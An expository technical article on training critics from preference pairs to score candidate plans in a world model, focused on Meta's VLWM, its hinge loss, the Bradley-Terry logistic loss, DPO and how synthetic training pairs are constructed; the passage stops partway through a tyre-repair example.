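# Critics trained on preference pairs to choose among plans in a world model

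## Planning with a world model and a critic

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a desired one. A planner can try actions in the real world, or it can first test them in a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the state that follows from a given state and action. To use a world model, the planner needs a way to compare predicted outcomes. This is often a *critic*, a learned function that takes a goal and a predicted course of events and returns a single number. If lower is better, the number is called a *cost*; a reward or value is a cost with the sign reversed. Engineers can train a critic on pairs of examples, one better and one worse, much as chatbot developers train a model to predict which of two answers people prefer.

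Suppose the goal is to cook tomato and eggs, and a camera shows a kitchen with a cold skillet, eggs, tomatoes, oil, salt and pepper. A component called the *proposer* generates several *candidate plans*, each a sequence of actions. One plan heats the skillet, whisks and salts the eggs, cooks them, takes them out, softens the tomatoes in the same pan and puts the eggs back in. Another has the same steps in the wrong order, so the eggs go into the pan before they are cracked. A third starts well but then switches to repairing a bicycle tyre. For each plan, the world model predicts the series of states that would follow, called the plan's *rollout*. For example, the skillet goes from cold to hot, and the eggs go from whole to liquid to curds. The critic scores each rollout against the goal, and the planner carries out the plan with the best score or shows it to the cook.

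This scheme is attractive because the agent doesn't carry out any plan until it has compared the candidates. But any of the components can make it fail. The proposer may supply no plan that would work, in which case the set of candidates lacks *coverage* and even a perfect critic can't choose a good plan. The world model may predict the wrong consequences. Even if the proposer and world model both work properly, the critic may give the lowest cost to the wrong rollout.

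### Why prediction is not enough

A world model can be very accurate and still give no guidance about what to do. A model trained on kitchen videos may predict that eggs stirred for two minutes set into curds and that eggs left for twenty minutes burn, but these predictions don't indicate which outcome the cook wanted. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the converse point in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a reward model, value function or critic is not by itself a world model, because it summarizes how useful a situation is, not how it changes.

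Some designs train the world model to predict rewards along with states, which limits it to tasks for which someone has supplied a reward. If the world model only predicts states and a separate critic evaluates plans, the world model can learn from any recording of people doing things, even one that isn't labelled with whether they succeeded. A *goal-conditioned* critic, which takes the goal as an input, can then judge plans for different tasks, such as cooking eggs or fixing a bicycle tyre.

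How a planner scores a plan depends on how the world model represents states. Many world models represent a state as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that a trained neural network computes from an image. The planner can then run a picture of the finished dish through the same network to get a goal vector, and measure its distance from the predicted final vector, using either the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates (L1) or the straight-line distance (L2). This *latent distance* requires no preference pairs and no separately trained critic. Because latent distance and a critic's score are derived so differently, evidence that one works or fails does not show whether the other works.

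When a world model describes states in sentences, comparing the words doesn't reliably show how similar the states are. "The eggs have set" and "the omelette is firm" describe similar states but share hardly a word, whereas "the skillet is hot" and "the skillet is not hot" describe opposite states in nearly the same words. Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*, because their Vision Language World Model (VLWM), built at Meta's research laboratory FAIR, describes the world in English. They trained a second language model to measure the distance between meanings.

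Plans can also be scored without a trained critic. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) prompted one large language model both to propose actions and to predict the resulting states in plain language. On Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging blocks into prescribed stacks, they scored each step partly by the probability the model assigned to the action and partly by the number of goal conditions the predicted state met. For other problems, they could ask the model whether a step was correct and use the probability of "Yes" as a reward. Counting conditions works in Blocksworld because the goal is a short list of facts about which block sits on which, but no such list exists for a well-cooked dish, let alone for every task in a large collection of household videos.

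### What VLWM produces

VLWM is a network of eight billion parameters that began as a vision-language model, one that takes images and text and writes text. Its critic is a separate and smaller language model of one billion parameters. The input to VLWM consists of a configuration, which acts as a standing instruction, and a context, which can be video, text or both. The output is one long text in a fixed order, which Chen and colleagues write as

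$$[\text{config, context}] \rightarrow [\text{goal, interpretation, } \langle A_0, \Delta S_0\rangle, \dots, \langle A_N, \Delta S_N\rangle]$$

where each $A$ is an action and each $\Delta S$ the change of state that it brings about.

Users tend to state goals as short phrases, such as "cook tomato and eggs", that leave out most of what would count as success. VLWM therefore also writes an interpretation of the goal, which describes the initial state (the ingredients and tools are ready) and the final one (whisked eggs of a uniform texture, soft tomatoes coated with egg, salt and pepper to taste). It then writes the actions, each with a paragraph on its effects. The paragraph for "Preheat the skillet on the stove", for example, explains that the skillet has gone from cold to hot and that the oil will keep the eggs from sticking. The full example has ten actions, the last of which, presenting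 the finished dish, is of a type that the researchers' instructions for preparing the training data exclude as purely presentational.

Those instructions call for text that covers the purpose of the action and whether the change of state contributes to the overall goal, as well as the change itself. So although VLWM trains without rewards, its rollouts contain many comments on progress ("making it ready for serving") before the critic scores them. VLWM therefore separates prediction from evaluation less fully than the general scheme does.

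VLWM learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in texts that other models extracted from about 180,000 videos and from a collection of written reasoning. This training lets it act as a world model, predicting the next state from a state and an action, and also as its own proposer, writing a plausible next action for a given state.

There are accordingly two ways to get a plan out of it. In the direct mode, VLWM writes the text from beginning to end and the planner takes the actions as they come. This is cheap, and Chen and colleagues recommend it for short and familiar tasks, but an action stays in the plan once the model has written it, and a model that imitates recordings also imitates the mistakes in them. In the search mode, the proposer (VLWM itself or another language model) supplies several candidate plans, VLWM writes a rollout for each, and the critic computes

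$$C = \text{critic}(\{\text{goal, interpretation}\}, \{\text{trajectory}\})$$

for every one. The planner keeps the plan with the lowest $C$, to which a user may add penalties for breaking safety rules or other constraints. Chen and colleagues call the two modes "system-1" and "system-2", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, instinctive thought and slow, deliberate thought, an analogy that Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, also use.

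In one example from Chen and colleagues, a plan for "make beef tacos" that fries onions, garlic and beef, fills the shells and adds cheese has a cost of −4.86, while a plan that opens with a garbled instruction about a slow cooker has a cost of 3.03. Other differences in cost are harder to explain. For "replace SIM card", the plans with costs of −5.43 and 4.24 both eject the tray, put a card in it and push the tray back into the phone. The higher-cost plan omits taking the old card out, and it ends by laying the phone on a flat surface and displaying the result. Perhaps the missing step justifies a gap of nearly ten points, but one cannot tell, because the critic gives only a number without reasons.

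### Preference pairs, triplets and reward models

A *preference pair* consists of two answers or plans for the same goal, one marked better than the other. A *semantic-similarity triplet* consists of a query, a text that matches it and a text that does not. For example, the query might be a question, with one sentence that answers it and another about something else. Researchers compile triplets to teach models which texts are close in meaning. Chen and colleagues turn triplets into preference pairs to get more training data for their critic, treating the query as the goal and the matching text as the better answer.

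A *reward model* is a network trained on preference pairs to score the better answer higher. To train a chatbot, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, fit a reward model to them, and adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions (2022)* lists chatbot work from that year alongside earlier studies of simulated robots, because all of them fit a reward function to observed preferences in the same basic way.

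VLWM's critic closely resembles these reward models. It takes a request and a text, returns one number, and is trained with a loss that compares the numbers within a pair. Some of its training pairs come from chatbot datasets, with the user's question as the goal and the chatbot's answer as the plan. The main difference is that VLWM's critic ranks rollouts during planning and leaves the world model unchanged, whereas a chatbot's reward model is used during training to change the model that writes the answers.

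A critic trained on preference pairs is less like a critic in reinforcement learning than the shared name suggests. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards for its actions, and the critic is usually a *value function*, which estimates the return, the total reward still to come from a given state. It learns from returns the agent has observed. If the value function predicts 10 and the agent goes on to collect 6, the error is 4, and training can reduce it. A critic that learns only which of two plans is better does not measure its costs in units of reward, and adding 100 to all of them would leave every pair in the same order.

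The critic's costs can be compared only between plans for the same goal, because the two plans in a training pair always share a goal. For the same reason, a low cost doesn't guarantee that a plan will succeed. Of the plans that Chen and colleagues print, the one with the lowest cost (−7.58) is for using a tapping gun, and its final step is to fill the gun with disposable scoops. A sensible plan for cooking rice has a higher cost (−4.31), but that doesn't make it the worse plan. Preference data are much easier to obtain, though, because the labeler has to determine only which plan is better, not how good either one is.

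### Where the idea comes from

Planning by prediction is much older than learned world models. According to *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), engineers have used model-predictive control since the 1950s. This method uses a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The controller finds the best sequence of actions over the next several steps, carries out only the beginning of it, observes the result and plans again. Replanning from new observations in this way is called *closed-loop* planning.

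LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed in the same paper an architecture for autonomous agents in which a learned world model replaces the engineer's equations. An actor proposes action sequences, the world model predicts the resulting states, and a cost module turns those states into one number that measures the agent's "discomfort". That number is the sum of a hard-wired intrinsic cost, which covers present conditions such as damage, hunger or the breach of a built-in rule, and the output of a trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic costs. The critic retrieves past states from memory with the intrinsic costs that followed them and learns to predict the costs from the states, which makes it a value function in the sense of reinforcement learning. Dawid and LeCun distinguish the architecture as a whole from reinforcement learning because the cost function is known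 and every module is differentiable, so the agent need not act in reality to find out the cost of an action. Much of this was a sketch, and Meta's first public account, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), listed the precise method of training the critic among the things still to be defined.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used pairwise comparisons to train agents, aiming at tasks that people can recognize when done but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula. They showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network learned a reward function from the answers while the agent learned to earn more of that reward. In some domains people found comparisons easier to give than absolute scores, and a typical comparison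 took three to five seconds. With about an hour of such feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. Christiano and colleagues likened the learned reward to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win. In earlier work, Akrour and colleagues (2012) asked for comparisons of whole trajectories, which are closer to what a critic of plans has to compare. The agents in the 2017 experiments had no world model with which to plan and learned by acting in games and simulations.

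VLWM combines these two lines of work. Chen and colleagues say they build on LeCun's architecture, but they use a critic trained on preference pairs to fill the role of the cost. LeCun's critic predicts an intrinsic cost that the agent can later measure, so experience can correct the critic. VLWM has no intrinsic cost for its critic to predict, and the training that Chen and colleagues describe doesn't use the results of executed plans to correct the critic's scores.

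## The loss that turns pairs into a score

Preference pairs show only which of two plans is better, but the planner needs a score for each plan on its own. The critic can learn these scores from pairs through a loss function, a formula that turns its scores for the two plans in a pair into one measure of error. Training adjusts the critic's parameters to reduce that error over many pairs.

In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) assign each trajectory its own cost and predict the preference from the difference between the two costs. They describe training a network to take two plans at once and predict which is better as the straightforward approach, but it gives a model-predictive controller nothing to minimize. With separate costs, twenty candidate plans need twenty evaluations, whereas comparing every pair would take 190.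 Separate costs also rule out cycles in which A is better than B, B is better than C and C is better than A.

### The logistic loss

Let $C_{\text{pos}}$ be the cost of the better plan in a pair and $C_{\text{neg}}$ the cost of the worse one. The gap $g = C_{\text{neg}} - C_{\text{pos}}$ is positive when the critic has the two in the right order. A model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects this gap to the choices of a fallible judge. Give each plan a positive strength $e^{-C}$, and suppose that the judge picks a plan with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths. The probability of picking the better plan is then

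$$P = \frac{e^{-C_{\text{pos}}}}{e^{-C_{\text{pos}}} + e^{-C_{\text{neg}}}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}} = \sigma(g)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

The best critic, on this model, is the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the individual ones. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum, so each pair contributes

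$$L_{\text{logistic}} = -\log \sigma(g) = \log(1 + e^{-g})$$

Chatbot reward models are usually trained with this loss, written with rewards in place of costs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also describes the usual network, which is a pretrained language model with its word-predicting layer replaced by a linear layer with a single output. Krupa and colleagues use the same loss to learn a cost for a controller.

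### VLWM's squared hinge loss

Chen and colleagues train their critic with a different formula. In the form that they presumably intended, it is

$$L_{\text{critic}} = \max(0,\; m + C_{\text{pos}} - C_{\text{neg}})^2 + \lambda\,(C_{\text{pos}}^2 + C_{\text{neg}}^2)$$

with a margin $m$ of 1 and a weight $\lambda$ of 0.01. The first term is a squared *hinge*. It falls to zero once the better plan's cost is lower by at least the margin, and stays there. The second term is a small penalty on costs far from zero.

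In the version of the paper dated 9 September 2025, the equation has a minus sign in front of the hinge, so minimizing it as written would reward wrong orderings. If the critic placed a pair in the wrong order by a distance $d$, with costs of $d/2$ and $-d/2$, the first term would contribute $-(1+d)^2$ and the penalty only $0.005d^2$, so training could reduce the loss without limit by making the error larger. Maximizing the formula wouldn't work either, because the second term would then reward extreme costs. The sign is almost certainly a misprint, because the surrounding text speaks of minimizing the loss and of giving valid continuations lower costs than irrelevant ones, which the critic does in the researchers' own tests. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, contains a similar slip, adding a positive multiple of a squared penalty to an objective meant to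 be maximized.

Suppose the critic gives a cost of 0.2 to the correct tomato-and-egg plan and 0.5 to the version that cooks the eggs before cracking them. The order is right, but the gap is only 0.3. The hinge is $1 + 0.2 - 0.5 = 0.7$, its square is 0.49, and the penalty adds $0.01 \times (0.04 + 0.25) = 0.0029$, for a total of about 0.493. If training moves the costs to −0.5 and 0.5, the hinge falls to zero and only the penalty of 0.005 remains.

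Those costs are very close to the best possible. For any given gap, the penalty is smallest when the two costs lie at equal distances on either side of zero, at $-g/2$ and $g/2$. Up to the margin, the loss for an isolated pair is therefore

$$(1-g)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}g^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $g = 2/(2+\lambda)$, or about 0.995 for $\lambda = 0.01$, so the penalty keeps the gap just below the margin.

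The two taco plans described earlier have costs of −4.86 and 3.03, a gap of nearly eight, which is surprising because the loss for a single pair doesn't favor so wide a gap. Overlapping pairs may explain it. Chen and colleagues compare a partial plan with the same plan plus a valid next step, and also with the same plan plus an irrelevant step. If the partial plan has a cost of 0, the loss is lowest when the other two have costs of about −0.99 and 0.99, which puts them almost two apart although no pair compares them. When the plan with the valid step is the starting point for another pair, its own valid continuation must have an even lower cost. A gap of eight could therefore reflect several steps of difference. It doesn't mean the critic is eight times as confident as it would be with a gap of one.

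The critic starts from Meta's language model Llama-3.2-1B and trains for one pass over its data. This takes about 2,700 updates on batches of 128, or about 346,000 examples, on one machine with eight processors. That is a small training run for a language model. Training VLWM took about five days on twelve such machines.

### The constant that pairs leave open

Both losses depend only on the gap between two plans' costs (apart from VLWM's small penalty), so one can add a different constant to the costs for each goal without changing how well they fit the preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues state this for reward models. If $r(x,y)$ fits the preferences, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer, then $r(x,y) + C(x)$ fits them equally well for any function $C$ of the prompt alone. In a planner, one could add 10 to the cost of every plan for cooking rice and subtract 10 from the cost of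 every plan for mending a tyre, and no training pair would show the difference.

The constant doesn't affect the choice among plans for one goal, but it does affect other uses of the score. For example, a planner that proceeds only if the cost is below −2 would treat rice and tyres differently for no reason. Eisenstein and colleagues met the problem when they combined several reward models by taking the median or the lowest of their scores, which is meaningless if each model has its own constant. To fix this, they penalized $(r^+ + r^-)^2$, the square of the sum of the two rewards in a pair. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses the same penalty in a reward model for mathematical reasoning.

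VLWM's penalty differs slightly, and a line of algebra shows how:

$$C_{\text{pos}}^2 + C_{\text{neg}}^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(C_{\text{pos}} + C_{\text{neg}})^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(C_{\text{neg}} - C_{\text{pos}})^2$$

The first half penalizes the sum of the pair's two scores, which centres them on zero. The second half penalizes the gap between them, so the best gap is less than 1. A penalty on the sum alone would not constrain the gap.

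With centring, only one choice of the constant minimizes the loss. If the critic could shift its costs for each goal separately, it would make the costs in that goal's training pairs average zero. Zero would then mean "average among the texts that happened to appear with this goal", which is a poor basis for comparing plans across goals. Suppose one pair contains two excellent plans for cooking rice and another contains two hopeless plans for mending a tyre. A critic that fitted both pairs perfectly would give the plans in each pair costs of −0.4975 and 0.4975, so the second-best rice plan, though excellent, would look worse than the better tyre plan.

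A real critic is one network for all goals, so it may learn that irrelevant steps raise the cost whatever the task, which may make its scores roughly comparable across goals. But the loss doesn't ensure this, and no pair has centred the costs for a goal that was absent from training.

Making scores comparable requires information from outside the pairs, such as labels on individual plans that record whether each one succeeded. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on labels for single texts, such as whether a summary is factually accurate, don't have the free constant. It takes less work to subtract the score of a fixed reference plan for the same goal, such as doing nothing. This cancels the constant, but the result only measures improvement over the reference.

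### Why the right order is not enough

Chen and colleagues describe the critic's output as a semantic distance from the goal. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, since a distance can't be negative and the penalty pushes about half the costs below zero. More importantly, any change to the costs that preserves their order fits the same comparisons. A critic that gives three plans costs of 1, 2 and 3 ranks them the same way as one that gives them 1, 2 and 300, but read as distances, the second set of costs would put the third plan much farther from the goal. The margin and the penalty favour some scales over others, but neither measures how much work remains.

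Krupa and colleagues simulated three masses joined by springs, using a formula in place of a human judge. From each pair of trajectories, the formula selected the one with the lower quadratic cost, a weighted sum of squared positions, velocities and forces. From 1,000 pairs, their method learned a cost that ordered 99.8% of 500 test pairs correctly. A controller that minimized this learned cost had an average true cost only 1.3% higher than that of a controller given the true formula. But the learned weights did not necessarily resemble the true ones. The true matrices had entries only on the diagonal, while the learned ones typically had large entries elsewhere. The researchers also had to put a lower bound on one weight to limit how freely the whole cost could be rescaled.

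The wrong weights did little harm in that experiment. In a second experiment, the formula preferred trajectories that settled quickly near the target. A cost learned from only 20 pairs ordered 90.6% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 83.2% for random weights, but the controller took a median of 16 time steps to settle with the learned cost and 10 with the random weights. The learned cost led to worse control despite its higher accuracy because the controller searches among trajectories that the pairs may not represent. With 1,000 pairs, the median fell to 8.

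The score is also not a probability of success. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(g)$ estimates how often a judge would prefer one plan to another, and a judge may consistently prefer the less disastrous of two plans that both fail. Some reward models apply the sigmoid to a single score. The result looks like a probability because it lies between 0 and 1, but with pair data alone it depends on the free constant. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) also observes that these outputs often saturate near 0 or 1, where even a substantial change in the score barely changes the output.

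Some planners use the slope of the cost to adjust their actions, and a cost that only ranks plans correctly may be of little help to them. A critic that gave 0 to every good plan and 1 to every bad plan would order every good–bad pair correctly, but its slope would be zero almost everywhere, so it wouldn't show how to improve a bad plan. Engineers can avoid this by restricting the form of the cost. The quadratic costs in Krupa and colleagues' experiments slope towards their minimum from every side. Their method also permits neural networks with kinks, but they warn that the controller doesn't guarantee stability in this general setting.

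### Noisy labels and large gaps

The two losses differ most when the critic is confident, whether it is right or wrong about the label. The table leaves out VLWM's small penalty. "Pull" is the rate at which the loss falls as the gap grows, so it measures how strongly the pair changes the critic.

| Gap $g$ | Logistic loss | Logistic pull | Squared hinge loss | Squared hinge pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
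| −5 | 5.007 | 0.993 | 36 | 12 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |

A gap of −5 can mean either that the critic is badly mistaken or that the label is wrong. Wrong labels are hard to avoid when a program makes the worse plan by shuffling the steps of a good one, because some changes in order do no harm, such as chopping the tomatoes before whisking the eggs. Under the logistic loss, a pair with a gap of −5 produces about twice the gradient of a pair on which the critic is undecided. Under the squared hinge it produces six times the gradient, and the ratio keeps growing with the size of the disagreement. A few wrong labels can therefore do more damage to VLWM's critic than to one trained with the logistic loss. The penalty on large costs limits the damage somewhat, but it is weak at a weight of 0.01.

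At the other end of the table, the squared hinge has the advantage. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so if every label for a pair agrees, widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the loss slightly. In practice the effect soon becomes tiny, as *ENCORE* (2025) points out for correct, confident predictions. Centring the pair doesn't stop the gap from growing, because the scores can still move apart symmetrically. The squared hinge is zero once the gap reaches the margin, so training can concentrate on pairs that the critic still ranks wrongly or scores too closely. This suits pairs built by a program, whose labels agree by construction.

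When people disagree about a pair, both losses are minimised by a smaller gap between the two plans' scores. If a fraction $q$ of the labels favours the first plan, then for this pair alone the logistic loss is smallest at a gap of $\log(q/(1-q))$, and VLWM's loss at $2(2q-1)/(2+\lambda)$. With 80% of labels in favour, the gaps are 1.39 and 0.60. A smaller gap can therefore mean that the labellers were divided rather than that the plans were similar in quality.

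Noise that varies between pairs can even reverse the order. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three options, illustrated here with one choice of numbers. A beats each of B and C in 52.5% of comparisons, and B beats C in 62.2%, so the majority preferences give the order A, B, C. But a Bradley–Terry fit with equal numbers of comparisons gives B a reward of about 0.33, A about 0.27 and C zero, because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. This could happen if labelers notice some kinds of difference more readily than others. Switching to the squared hinge wouldn't help, because for gaps this small it leads to the same equations at half the scale and also puts B first.

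### Training the planner instead of a critic

Preference pairs can also train the planner directly, with no separate critic. The method is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced for language models. It starts from a model $\pi^*$ that earns as much reward as possible while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the formula for the probability that such a model writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Solved for the reward, it becomes

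$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\beta$ sets the importance of staying close to the reference and $Z(x)$ is a normalizing factor. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over all possible answers, but it depends only on the prompt. It is therefore one of the constants that cancel within a pair, and the weakness that makes scores incomparable across goals is here what makes the method practical. One puts the log-ratio into the logistic loss and trains the language model itself.

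*World Modeling Makes a Better Planner* (Wang, Fei and colleagues, 2025) trains one planner with two DPO losses, a method called Dual Preference Optimization (D²PO). One loss raises the probability of a better next action relative to a worse one, given the goal and what has happened so far. The other raises the probability of the correct description of the next state relative to descriptions of the states that other actions would have produced. The second loss teaches the planner to predict consequences, but when the planner acts, it writes the next action directly, without generating or comparing rollouts.

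They tested the method on simulated household tasks, such as chilling an apple and putting it on the table. A seven-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate successful trajectories completed 44.6% of tasks in familiar scenes. Adding the action pairs raised this to 53.9%, and adding the state pairs raised it to 58.1%. In unfamiliar scenes the figures were 50.8%, 57.6% and 61.5%. The state pairs also improved two other base models by about five points each in familiar scenes. Learning to predict consequences evidently helped the planner choose actions even without search. The experiments didn't include a planner that searches with a trained critic, so they don't show which use of the pairs works better.

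D²PO is fast because its planner needs neither a set of candidates nor a rollout for each. But it leaves no explicit scorer to search with, so an engineer can't improve a difficult plan by having a critic compare more candidates, or replace the critic while keeping the planner.

The log-ratio could in principle serve as a score, because every model trained this way contains an implicit reward. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit rewards with separately trained reward models, using the same data, loss and initial language models. The separate reward models were generally more accurate on familiar kinds of answers and on paraphrased or translated ones, but the implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. An earlier paper, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the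 Implicit Reward Model* (2024), found that implicit rewards consistently did worse than separate reward models.

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. The reward comes from the probability of a particular string, so training that raises it for one sentence may leave it unchanged, or even lower it, for another sentence with the same meaning. This is a serious drawback for a planner whose world model describes states in English.

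The researchers also tested whether implicit rewards do worse because the model must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They trained both kinds of reward model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly ahead of the separate model's 98.0%, yet the language model behind it could not produce any valid routes. A planner trained with DPO might likewise recognize a good plan that it would almost never write, but only if another proposer supplied the plan and the planner scored it.

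## Where the pairs come from

A critic can learn only the distinctions that its training pairs contain, so what it learns depends on how someone decided which plan in each pair was better. Chen and colleagues made some of the pairs for VLWM's critic by editing plans that a language model had extracted from videos and written reasoning. They took the rest from public datasets built for training chatbots and search systems, and collected no new human judgements. The table gives an invented example of each kind of pair.

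| Source | Goal | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, valid step | Fix a flat tyre | Remove the wheel; take out the tube; patch the hole | Remove the wheel; take out the tube |
| Progress, unrelated step | Fix a flat tyre | Remove the wheel; take out the tube | Remove the wheel; take out the tube; whisk the eggs |
| Shuffled steps | Fix a flat tyre | Remove the wheel; take out the tube; patch the hole | Patch the hole; remove the wheel; take out the tube |
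| Preference data | "Why does my bike squeak?" | An answer that explains how to clean and oil the chain | "Bikes often squeak." |
| Semantic triplets | "Who invented the pneumatic tyre?" | A sentence that names the inventor | A sentence about how factories make tyres |
| Caption trees | "A man repairs a bicycle tyre" | Captions of the repair in their real order | The same captions in random order |

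### Plans recovered from recordings

The unedited plans come from HowTo100M, a collection of instructional web videos, and NaturalReasoning, a collection of written reasoning. A long video contains too much detail for a large model to process whole, so Chen and colleagues first compress it into a "Tree of Captions". A video encoder turns the video into a sequence of vectors. A clustering algorithm then merges neighbouring segments, at each step choosing the merger that adds the least variation within a segment, until one segment covers the whole video. A captioning model describes each segment of at least five seconds. The top caption summarizes the whole video, and the captions below it describe progressively shorter stretches.

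Meta's language model Llama 4 Maverick reads these captions, along with a transcript of any speech, and drafts a goal and a plan. It then criticizes and revises its draft twice. For NaturalReasoning, the written reasoning replaces the captions. The two collections yield about 2.2 million plans, averaging about five steps each.

Llama is instructed to summarize what the actions in the segment achieved and to use that summary as the goal. The final state in the goal's interpretation must combine all the changes that the actions caused. A plan in these data therefore achieves its goal almost by definition, because Llama derives the goal from the result. If a cook tries to make an omelette and it falls apart, the extracted goal may well be to make scrambled eggs. Deriving goals this way makes a huge collection of unlabelled video usable, but it leaves the critic with no examples of people trying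 to do something and failing, so the bad plans have to be created artificially.

Chen and colleagues also use the caption trees directly. They take part of a tree and treat its top caption as the goal and its lowest captions as the trajectory, presumably editing these in the same ways to get the worse member of each pair. The "goal" here describes footage and may not be something anyone wanted to bring about. In the example they print, the top caption mentions a man repairing a bicycle tyre, but also his black gloves, a tool chest and a second person in a grey shirt. One of the lowest captions describes a video camera on a fishing rod at the end of the man's arm, which is almost certainly a mistake by the captioning model. A critic can learn from such text which details belong with which summary. This helps it recognize stray steps, but falls well short of teaching it to judge whether a plan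 would work.

### Adding and shuffling steps

In the progress pairs, Chen and colleagues compare a partial plan with its valid continuation and with an irrelevant one, whose extra steps come from an unrelated task. Training pushes the costs towards

$$C_{\text{good}} < C_{\text{base}} < C_{\text{bad}}$$

The better text is longer in the first comparison and shorter in the second, so a critic can't get both right by always preferring the longer text or always preferring the shorter one.

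The critic could get the progress pairs right just by checking that the plan stays on one subject. A step about whisking eggs stands out in a tyre repair because it shares no vocabulary with the other steps. The mistakes a competent proposer makes are harder to spot, such as sticking a patch on a wet tube or pumping the tyre to half its proper pressure. The progress pairs don't deliberately include on-topic steps that do harm or repeat work already done, so the critic may learn to treat every plausible step about tyres as progress.

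One of the printed plans fits this worry. For cooking rice in a rice cooker, the plan with a cost of 3.91 reads much like an ordinary recipe, except that "Analytical balance assessment" appears between starting the cooker and opening it. That phrase may explain much of the high cost, but the plan has other oddities, and one example isn't enough to confirm it.

Shuffled pairs are meant to make the critic sensitive to order. The rule is $C_{\text{base}} < C_{\text{shuffled}}$, and both texts contain the same steps, so the critic can't tell them apart by length or subject matter. But some shuffled plans still work. In a five-step version of the tomato-and-egg recipe, the cook heats the skillet, whisks the eggs, chops the tomatoes, cooks the eggs, then adds the tomatoes. The last step needs all the others. Cooking the eggs needs a hot skillet and whisked eggs, but the cook can chop the tomatoes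 at any point before the last step. Eight of the 120 possible orders work, including the original. A random shuffle would thus produce a working plan about once in fifteen times, and the rule would still label it worse than the original, even if the shuffle changed nothing. For a task whose steps don't depend on one another, such as packing a suitcase, most of the labels would be wrong, and the squared hinge is especially sensitive to wrong labels.

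The shuffled texts may also be too easy. Each step in these data consists of an action and a paragraph on its effects, and if the two move together, the paragraphs will contradict each other. In the printed rollout, for example, the cook pours the eggs into "the preheated pan", which makes no sense if the pan is still cold. During planning, however, VLWM receives the misordered actions and writes new paragraphs for them, which may be fluent and consistent, with the pan already hot for no stated reason. A critic that had learned to detect bad order from contradictions between paragraphs would then have no contradictions to find. The same applies to irrelevant steps, since VLWM might invent a connection between them and the goal.

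### Answers and search results as plans

The preference data come from UltraFeedback, Orca DPO pairs and Math-Step-DPO. The question serves as the goal and the answer as the plan. These examples are quite unlike the critic's input during planning because they don't separately describe how the world changes. They do add variety, since people ask chatbots about far more than the tasks they film.

The critic learns from these pairs which answers a judge preferred. In UltraFeedback the judge was a language model. Human and model judges usually read an answer without carrying it out, so they may reward clear, thorough instructions that cannot be followed. Math-Step-DPO has less of this problem because its pairs compare individual steps in mathematical reasoning, which are right or wrong. For example, one continuation of $3x + 6 = 15$ might give $3x = 9$ and the other $3x = 21$. The worse step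 is on topic and well formed but mistaken, which is the kind of error missing from the progress pairs. It is an open question whether a critic that learns to detect such errors in algebra will also detect them in plans for kitchen tasks.

The triplets come from five datasets. MS MARCO, SQuAD, HotpotQA and Natural Questions contain questions with text that answers them, and FEVER contains factual claims with text for checking them. Treating the query as the goal fits the description of the critic's cost as a semantic distance, and the datasets cover many subjects. But the critic learns from them to judge relevance, or at best whether a text contains the information needed to answer or check a query.

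Relevance is a poor guide to some necessary steps. "Turn off the water at the mains" hardly resembles "replace the kitchen tap", while "a new tap can transform a kitchen" resembles it closely and accomplishes nothing. A text can also be relevant to a claim because it refutes the claim. For rollouts, the greater danger is probably that the text contains a statement of success. VLWM's paragraphs often include remarks on whether the goal is near, and "the tyre now holds air" closely matches "fix a flat tyre" whether or not the repair would last.

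### When the sources disagree

Suppose a nail has punctured a bicycle tyre and is still stuck in it, and the proposer offers two plans. The first clearly explains each step of taking off the wheel, removing the inner tube, finding the hole, cleaning the rubber, applying a patch, putting everything back and inflating the tyre to the recommended pressure. But it never tells the cyclist to look inside the tyre, so the nail soon makes a new hole. The second plan is terse, but it works: "Wheel off. Tube out. Fill a washing-up bowl. Hold tube under, mark the bubbles. Pull nail out of tyre. Patch. Refit. Pump."

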